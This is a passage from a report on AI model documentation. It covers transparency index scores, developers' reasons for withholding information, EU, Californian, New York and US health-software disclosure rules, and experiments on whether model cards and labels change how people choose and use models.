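| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers | No |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | No |

The spread is hard to reconcile with full unravelling, under which nearly everyone would disclose nearly everything. It looks more like the version in which disclosure has drawbacks for the company and only some readers are attentive. The three highest scorers and Amazon all sell mainly to other businesses. These four average 68, compared with 30 for the seven companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information because they build products on the model and take on some of its risks.

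Companies also tend to publish what helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of their model's capabilities at release, but only four reported tests of its risks. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can raise a model's score. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Every company published its terms of use, which can help it in court.

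### Whether disclosure got worse

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but individual companies changed less than this suggests. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025 and two scored higher, and their average fell by only five or six points. The rest of the drop comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

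Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 a company had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised in the later stages of training. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores.

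A few comparisons avoid these problems. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but withheld it a year later, along with its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 described which behaviours it restricted, but the company released neither a technical report nor an equivalent description for Llama 4. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Over the same period, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The evidence therefore supports a decline at several prominent companies, but not a 17-point decline across the industry.

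The choice of indicators also affects which companies look open. *AI Transparency Atlas* used a group of language models to score the documentation of 50 models for completeness. xAI was among the highest scorers, with about 80%, but it tied for last in the Index with 14 points. The Index gives a third of its points to what goes into a model, and xAI disclosed almost nothing about that.

The leading developers have since replaced the models that Wan and colleagues scored, and some of their documents have become very long. According to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarises 28 model cards as trading cards, the document for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) is about 28,000 words long, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had imagined one or two pages. A longer document doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has become more open, because it can cover dozens of safety tests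 and still omit the size of the model.

### The reasons developers give

Companies that withhold information mostly cite competition. In its report, Anthropic uses the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google is more specific, arguing that the amount of computing power, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the training data, could help competitors work out its methods.

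IBM and Writer, however, both disclosed their training compute and what their models cost to build. IBM put the total for its Granite model at about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run. A company can therefore survive such disclosure, but Google might lose more by it than IBM, whose model was small and whose methods were probably worth less to a rival. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train, as one would expect if those models' secrets were more valuable.

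Commercial growth may not lead developers to disclose more, since a more valuable market raises both the reward for a good reputation and the loss from giving away a secret. In the model in *Random Disclosure Costs*, disclosure becomes no more likely when the stakes and the disclosure costs rise in proportion. Competition is a weaker reason for withholding facts that rivals can't use. For example, a competitor would probably gain little from the name of OpenAI's computing provider, which OpenAI had published a year earlier.

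Security is sometimes a good reason to withhold information. Google worries that attackers who know where its training data come from could plant harmful material there, and that technical details could help them reverse-engineer its models. The first concern applies to a list of websites, but hardly to the total amount of data. The second cannot explain why Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclose so little about their data, because they have already released their models' weights. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason to withhold other information, yet they earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft.

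*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on experience in computer security, which suggests that keeping flaws secret does not keep systems safe. It favours coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw report it responsibly so that the developer can deal with it. This is a good argument against hiding known flaws indefinitely, but a weaker one for publishing every detail of how a model was built, since those details are not flaws to be fixed.

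Legal exposure explains much of the silence about training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that developers said disclosing their data could create legal risks. The risk is real, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case shows. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk tests could also encourage lawsuits from customers whom a model harms. For readers, this is the least reassuring of the three reasons, because the information that puts a developer at legal risk may be the information that matters to other people. A developer with properly licensed data has less to fear and may even gain from saying so. IBM, for example, advertises its Granite models by contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. Silence about data is still only weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a developer with a good defence may also want to avoid an expensive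 lawsuit.

### Whether outside scoring draws out new information

When the Index began, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped that comparing companies would motivate them to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Part of this increase came from the researchers asking companies to submit information in 2024, instead of searching for it themselves as they had in 2023. But companies also published previously unpublished information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These new disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. Some disclosures were easy to make, such as confirming that a company used no human labour to create its training data, while others were more substantial, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

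The 2025 edition also produced new disclosures. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they guard against theft of their model weights. An earlier study of a partly different group of 16 companies found that, by the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing about their commitment to do this. Companies gained almost ten points on average during the period for contesting scores, though some of the increase came from corrections and clarifications rather than new disclosures. Many of IBM's answers closely follow the format of the researchers' examples, which suggests that precise requests make disclosure easier.

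Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of this gap exists because more open companies are more willing to take part. To estimate how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators, such as open weights and a change log, for which any disclosure would already be public. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the overall one, so asking companies directly probably brings out information that would otherwise stay private.

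The effect depends on cooperation, which has fallen. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third objected that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

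## What the law requires developers to document, and who checks it

A law on AI documentation can contain three separate duties: to publish, to be truthful, and to be tested. Suppose a company sells hospitals software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and has tested it at only one hospital. The duty to publish requires the company to write something under "external validation", and the duty to be truthful forbids it from claiming tests it never ran. The company can meet both by writing "none". Only the duty to be tested requires someone to try the software at another hospital.

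A duty to be truthful can make disclosure credible when buyers cannot check it. In the earlier example of three rival systems, the developer of the system worth 30 could gain 60 by passing it off as worth 90. If a regulator catches one lie in ten, the penalty must exceed 600 to make lying unprofitable.

The main laws combine these duties in different ways:

| Law | What the developer writes | Who can read it | Who checks it | Penalty for a false statement |
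|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical file, information for business customers, summary of training data | Regulators on request; business customers; the public (summary only) | The European Commission, when it chooses to | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Technical file, instructions for use | Regulators on request; customers (instructions) | Usually the developer, sometimes an outside body | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading the authorities |
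| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model | The public, apart from redactions | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public, apart from redactions | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
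| US health-records rule, HTI-1 (until 28 December 2026) | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Staff who use the software | Certification bodies, which check the software's functions | Possible loss of certification |

### The EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to write three documents. The most detailed is a technical file on the model's design, training, data, computing power, energy use and test results. Regulators see it only if they ask. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter document, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters but not the computing power used to train it. The public receives a summary of the training data. Under the Commission's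 template for this summary, companies list their main data sources, and large companies also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected from them.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, doesn't have to write the first two documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer still has to publish the summary.

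Most large developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way to show compliance with the Act. Meta declined to sign. The Code includes a standard form for documenting a model, which lists the intended readers of each item. It encourages companies to consider publishing some of the answers but does not require them to. A company can therefore comply with the Act and still score badly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because the Index counts publicly available information, while the Act mainly requires disclosure to regulators and business customers.

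The Act also requires testing, but only for models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. No regulator has to approve the results before release. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The power to evaluate matters because an official with only the technical file can spot a contradiction in it but cannot tell whether a test score is right.

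High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Before selling such a system, a developer will have to compile a technical file covering its design, its data, its foreseeable risks and the human oversight it needs. The file must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is intended to be used on, a figure Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include. The developer must keep the file for ten years, and customers receive instructions for use that contain some of the same information.

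For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the developer will assess its own system and sign a declaration that it complies. Arnold and colleagues based FactSheets on a similar supplier's declaration. Some biometric systems will need an outside assessor, as will many products that already need one under other laws, such as medical devices. None of this applies yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that developers would follow were not ready.

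### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more about safety than EU law does, but less about how they build their models. It covers developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

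A company can therefore comply by reporting that no outsider took part. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

SB 53 goes further on truthfulness by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which makes promises that would once have been voluntary enforceable. But because developers write these promises themselves, they have a reason to keep the wording loose. They can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

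California's law relies partly on insiders to check developers, and it protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries. If the Attorney General proves a violation, the penalty is at most $1 million. The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for misleading it. The Californian penalty alone is unlikely to deter such a company, although a court case could also damage its reputation.

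New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The Act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Its staff could compare different companies' documents, which a prosecutor who acts only on suspected violations has less reason to do.

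### The 31 facts about hospital software

The United States has already introduced and repealed one detailed documentation duty. Most American hospitals keep patient records in federally certified software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. When the government issued the documentation rule, certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

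The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, sets the conditions for the certificate. In December 2023, it finalised a rule called HTI-1, which The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of the tool to users.

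Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, lists the main topics, including who built the tool and who paid for it, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software had to present these facts in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Hospitals could also record and change entries. Developers had to manage the risks of their tools under a separate requirement.

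HTI-1 had strong publication requirements but required little testing. A developer that had never validated its sepsis alert at another hospital could mark that information as unavailable. ONC set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, and the certification bodies checked whether the software could display the required information, but not whether the tool performed as described.

Developers can cheat even on tests of what their software does. In 2017, the health records company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle a US government case about its certification. According to the government, the software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the company had put only the 16 codes that the certification test used into the software. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

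### The government's reasons for repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the source attributes and the risk-management duty. ONC argued that the attributes had not been useful. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with them while caring for patients. ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on its own patients, because of the existing rule.

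The expected savings had not appeared either. In 2023, ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate tools, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. It now said it had found no published research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

Developers of certified record software also complained of unequal treatment, since the duties applied to them but not to other companies selling similar tools to hospitals. ONC agreed that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. It argued that the duties held back innovation, and that removing them would comply with President Trump's January 2025 order to review rules that might hinder American leadership in AI.

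The evidence for the first argument is thin. ONC's source for the claim about clinicians is an April 2025 letter from the Electronic Health Record Association, which represents the companies that had to supply the information. The requirement had then been in effect for less than four months. Evidence of who opened a page would mostly be in the software's logs, which developers and hospitals don't normally publish. The lack of public evidence is therefore a poor basis for ONC's conclusion that the attributes had no value for organisations choosing a tool. A purchasing committee may find them useful even if clinicians are too busy to read them during care.

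ONC's argument about the savings is better. A government that imposes a cost because it estimates a $3 billion benefit should look for evidence of that benefit, although one year is a short time to find and publish it. The cost of the attributes themselves is unclear. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2025) estimated that developers would save more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each. But that figure covers all the proposed certification changes, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more.

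### California's reply and the final rule

The California Department of Justice (2026) answered these arguments in a letter from Attorney General Rob Bonta. His office had been asking hospitals since 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models and reported that vendors treated important information as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

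These answers are better evidence that hospitals needed the information than that they used it. The same is true of a survey Bonta cites from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents called AI transparency important, but people can value a document they seldom open. Bonta makes a stronger argument that if users find the documents difficult, ONC could improve them instead of abolishing them. He adds that inadequate or misleading documents would also be hard to use, and notes that Texas settled a case in 2024 with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

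The Texas case also shows that a duty to be truthful can exist without a duty to publish. Ordinary consumer law already covered what the company chose to claim, but it does little about a company that makes no claims. A developer can avoid mentioning external validation unless it must fill in a field for it, in which case it has to disclose any gap or risk making a false statement.

Bonta replied to the argument about unequal treatment that certification influences the whole market, because nearly all hospitals use certified software, and that ONC should not lower its standard to match companies it cannot regulate. He also argued that repeal would move work from developers to hospitals. Federal anti-discrimination law requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. After repeal, hospitals would still have this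 duty but would lose a standard source of the information they need to meet it.

TechTarget reported that WEDI, an electronic health data industry group, also opposed the changes to the requirements for decision tools. ONC's final rule, published in October 2026, removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still abolished both the source attributes and the risk-management duty. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

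The AI requirements end on 28 December 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing them, and some commenters pointed out that the documents' main readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. ONC repeated that clinicians rarely opened the documents and that the burden discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the anti-discrimination rule. But many decision tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review, and no federal regulator now requires a standard description of those tools or a test before use.

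Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may succeed, but a small clinic has less bargaining power. Buyers can also check how a tool performs in use, as Medicare did in a six-state pilot of AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Some of that increase may reflect difficult cases that the software left to people. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

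## Whether documentation changes how models are chosen and used

One of ONC's reasons for repealing the source attributes was that it knew of nobody in a hospital who had opened one. But even a log full of page views would not have shown that the attributes were useful, because a document can only help through what its readers go on to do. There are four outcomes to look for, and each needs its own evidence. For a newspaper that is considering Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, they would look like this:

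| Outcome | What it would mean at the newspaper | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads and understands the document | The engineer learns that version 1 did badly on sentences containing the word "gay" | Page views and a test of comprehension |
| The document changes which model they choose | The newspaper picks version 5 or a rival product | Choices by buyers with and without the document |
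| Users keep within the model's limits | Moderators make the final decision on each comment | Records of how newspapers run the software |
| People avoid harm | Fewer harmless comments about gay people disappear | Error rates at newspapers with and without the document |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The engineer may understand the weakness of version 1, but the newspaper may still choose it because a supplier has already installed it. The document has also worked if the engineer reads about a fault and the newspaper decides to do without the software, although the developer may see the lost customer as a failure.

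### Whether people read and understand the documents

Developers and websites such as Hugging Face could count how often people open a document and how far they scroll. Researchers have instead relied mostly on interviews and surveys, in which participants read the document because they were asked to. These studies can show what people think of a document they are given, but not whether they would have opened it on their own.

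For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and showed them a standard card for a program that labels sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand the card or know how to act on it, and all found it hard to skim because it had so much text. Six objected to the jargon. One said that some people read all the documentation first, while others turn to it only when they run into a problem. People in the second group have already chosen the model when they read its card.

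Experts could misread the results too. One initially thought a model did well for a particular group, then changed their mind after noticing how few examples the figure was based on.

Crisan and colleagues used these interviews to design an interactive card. Users can type in their own sentences, upload their own data or select a group of examples, and see how the model performs on them. The card also displays a warning when a group is too small for a reliable result. The newspaper's engineer could use such a card to test the classifier on real reader comments, which are unlike the template sentences in Jigsaw's test set.

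The researchers then showed both cards to 20 analysts who used machine learning or language processing at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. However, every analyst saw the standard card first and then a demonstration of the interactive one, which gave the new design an advantage. Crisan and colleagues also asked the analysts for opinions but did not test their understanding, so an analyst who had misunderstood the model could still say the card was clear. Four analysts complained of too much information.

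Shorter documents are popular as well. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports a study in which 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public compared a short card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a long report. Developers rated the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59. But some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions, and a short card may be pleasant to read partly because it omits the figure that would have changed the decision. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes a pilot in which practitioners preferred reorganised cards for general, medical and creative language models. It cautions that this preference is not definitive evidence that anyone's work improved.

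Even a reader who understands each card may be unable to compare two of them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, interviewed 12 engineers, evaluators and policy staff about the test results that developers and others publish. Ten of them discussed how a single score hides which parts of a test produced it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, may cover only the advanced problems in one version of the set. A buyer who compares this figure with a rival's score on the whole set will draw the wrong conclusion, even though both figures are correct.

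Reuel and colleagues built a website that traces each score to the exact test, subset and scoring rule, with one view for researchers and another for policy readers. The interviews are good evidence of what information readers find missing, but they cannot show that readers choose better models once they have that information.

### Whether a better card attracts users

Liang and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the effect of model cards. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Each had been created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model, taking about 40 minutes per card. The new cards averaged 597 words. The team added 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

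Liang and colleagues then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after it received its card. Downloads across the whole site might have changed in the same weeks, so they drew 92 similar models at random as controls and left their cards unchanged. To stop the most popular models from dominating the result, they divided each model's downloads by its average before the change, so that both groups started at 1.

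They analysed the data with a method called difference-in-differences:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP

Y is a model's downloads relative to its starting level. T is 1 for a model with a new card and 0 for a control, and P is 1 for the weeks after the change and 0 for the weeks before. Putting these values into the formula gives the expected downloads of each group:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
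| Controls | β₀ | β₀ + β₂ | β₂ |
| Models with new cards | β₀ + β₁ | β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ | β₂ + β₃ |

The effect of the cards, β₃, is the change among the models with new cards minus the change among the controls, β₂. This assumes that, without the new cards, downloads would have changed by the same proportion in both groups.

In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the controls, so the estimated effect is −0.2 percentage points, which is close to zero. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for the models with new cards, while downloads for the controls did not change significantly. If downloads for the controls had not changed at all, the effect would be 29 percentage points.

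Liang and colleagues suggest that the first batch did worse because people use models less around Thanksgiving, which fell in the weeks after the change. But Thanksgiving was on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches. The method should also remove any holiday effect, since a holiday would reduce downloads of the controls too, and downloads of the controls rose slightly. Chance is at least as plausible, because the second batch had only 16 models and its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.6% to 47.5%.

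The overall result depends on how one combines the batches. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, but an average that gives more weight to the more precise batch is only about 3%, hardly more than the controls gained in the first batch. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a useful effect or almost no effect.

Downloads are also a weak measure of use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, point out that the count includes automated requests. A program that fetches a model every time it starts can add hundreds of downloads without anyone making a new choice. Downloads are only loosely related to users' appreciation, as measured by likes. Across 66,909 models, the correlation between rankings by downloads and by likes was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

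A more basic problem is that a good model card should sometimes reduce downloads. If a developer adds a warning that a classifier fails on short comments, a newspaper whose readers write short comments should choose a different one. Liang and colleagues' experiment gives evidence about whether people choose a model, but it could not distinguish people who found a suitable model from those impressed by a professional-looking page.

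### The cards of popular models

Wu and colleagues had a much larger sample but did not run an experiment. They collected data on every public model on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, about 2.67 million. They removed models that were less than about six months old, were smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes) or had fewer than two likes, which left the 66,909 models. They then compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%.

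Among models ranked by downloads, the median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. The groups overlapped a great deal, and a randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to research papers and GitHub.

Wu and colleagues used a program that took 26 features of each model and predicted whether it was popular by downloads. The program achieved an AUC of 0.86. Card length was the most useful feature, since shuffling card lengths at random among the models lowered the AUC by 0.035, more than shuffling any other feature did. The AUC was still well above 0.5, the score for guessing, so the other features provided plenty of information.

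Wu and colleagues don't claim that longer cards make models popular. Popularity may instead lead to better cards, because a developer has more reason to write a good card for a model that thousands of people already use. A well-known company may also attract users by its name and employ people to write its cards. The researchers recorded what type of organisation had published a model, but did not measure the organisation's reputation.

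The features included the number of words, tables and links, but not whether the developer had described any limitations. Wu and colleagues read 18 cards of popular models and found that 17 had a code example, while 12 mentioned intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. They did not read a matching set of cards for less popular models, so we cannot tell from their sample whether popular models' cards are more likely to discuss these topics. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explain almost none of the variation in safety and governance terms, which suggests that they are not. People who download a model may care more about getting it to run, and a code example helps with that more than a list of risks does.

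### Whether labels lead to better choices

Researchers can tell whether people choose better only if some choices are known to be right. *When Life Gives You AI* reports an experiment in which 330 people made 30 decisions each. They judged whether pictures of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer either way.

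Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, given partial disclosure, also saw each system's accuracy in earlier tests. A last group, given full disclosure, saw the quality of the training data too. A third of the bad systems had high test accuracy that did not carry over to the participants' decisions because the training data were poor.

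The value of partial disclosure is clearest when six of the ten systems are bad. Someone who picks blindly has a 40% chance of a good system and can expect the following accuracy:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 15% = 45%

That is worse than answering alone. But only two of the six bad systems have high test accuracy. Someone who sees the labels can therefore rule out the other four and choose among six systems, four of them good:

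4/6 × 90% + 2/6 × 15% = 65%

Letting the AI decide now makes sense. But with nine bad systems, the same labels leave four candidates, only one of them good. The expected accuracy is then 34%, so people would do better to answer for themselves.

Participants with partial disclosure chose fewer bad systems. Compared with people who saw only names, they gave about 1.2 more correct answers out of ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

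But participants with labels handed over decisions to AI about as often as those without. They used the labels to decide which system to trust, but not whether to use one at all. Experience did little to make up for missing labels. Although participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, those without labels adjusted very little over 30 rounds. They used AI too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad.

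The researchers tested full disclosure on only 30 people, and only in the market with nine bad systems. They could identify the one good system with certainty, and they rarely chose another. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment could not separate these explanations.

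All the labels were true by design, so the experiment provides no evidence about false ones. Some were misleading, since a bad system could have a genuine but unrepresentative test score, but no seller chose which results to publish. People also saw only one or two ratings, placed next to the button they were about to press. Using those is very different from finding the relevant result in a 28,000-word system card.

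### Choosing with a fuller account of the risks

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had copied the risk text from another card. The team built a tool that gathers risks from the cards of similar models and from a database of real incidents. It uses a language model to sort the risks by use and suggest ways to reduce them.

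The researchers first tested the reports on 50 developers, who had to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Each developer wrote one email using the risk section of an original card and another, about a different model, using a report from the tool. About three-quarters preferred the report. The developers rated its coverage of risks at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the card, and its advice on reducing risks at 4.1, compared with 3.1. They did not find the report significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the task.

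In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a task in the media industry. With the tool's reports, they gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously. Choosing between models is closer to a real purchase than rating a document's clarity is. But neither model was known to be the right choice, so the study could show that people deliberated more, but not that they chose better.

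Greater caution is an improvement only if the risks are real. Rao and colleagues compared the risks retrieved by an early stage of their tool with the cards of popular models, and found that between a fifth and a third matched a risk the developer had listed. They argue that the original cards were incomplete, and when they looked closely at ten models, most of the additional risks were relevant. Still, a risk taken from a similar model's card is a reason to test for the problem, and someone who rejects a model because of it may reject the better one.

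### What patients respond to

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, studied people who would be on the receiving end of an AI system. They asked 340 American patients to imagine a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels for such a device. For each pair, they said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Because the labels differed in eight respects, the researchers could estimate how much each piece of information raised the probability that a patient would pick a device:

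| Information on the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval, rather than no mention of it | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A clinician checks the results, rather than no mention of it | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care, rather than no mention of it | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing, rather than having to opt out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
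| Endorsement by medical experts, rather than no mention of it | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| External rather than internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The accuracy figure on the label had six times as much effect on trust as the kind of validation behind it. The small effect of external validation is surprising, because without it the stated accuracy may not hold for other patients. Patients responded strongly to signs that someone else, such as a regulator or their own clinician, had checked the device or its results. They may have assumed that a regulator had already dealt with validation.

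The size of each effect also depends on the comparison Zhu and colleagues chose. Approval was either on the label or missing, whereas every label had some information about validation. A label stating that there had been no validation at all might have put patients off much more.

In a second experiment, the same patients looked at single labels. They agreed 84% of the time that a label was easy to understand, but again nobody tested whether they had understood it. The group was also well educated, with 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree. High accuracy raised trust by 22.0 points among patients with high health literacy and by 11.1 points among those with low health literacy, so labels may be least useful to the people who most need clear ones. Because the watch was imaginary, no patient wore it or acted on a warning, and the study measured only what patients said they would do.

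These results complicate a common piece of advice about documentation. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should start from the decision that a reader faces and publish whatever is material to it. In financial reporting, information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change the decision. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that has drafted recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope has it as a client.)

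The advice would spare investors benchmark scores that mean little to them. But a developer that decided what was material by watching how patients react would leave out external validation, which a hospital's purchasing committee might consider decisive. Readers react to information they already know how to use, so developers also need to ask what would affect the result of the decision and explain to readers why it matters.

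### Whether users respect a model's limits

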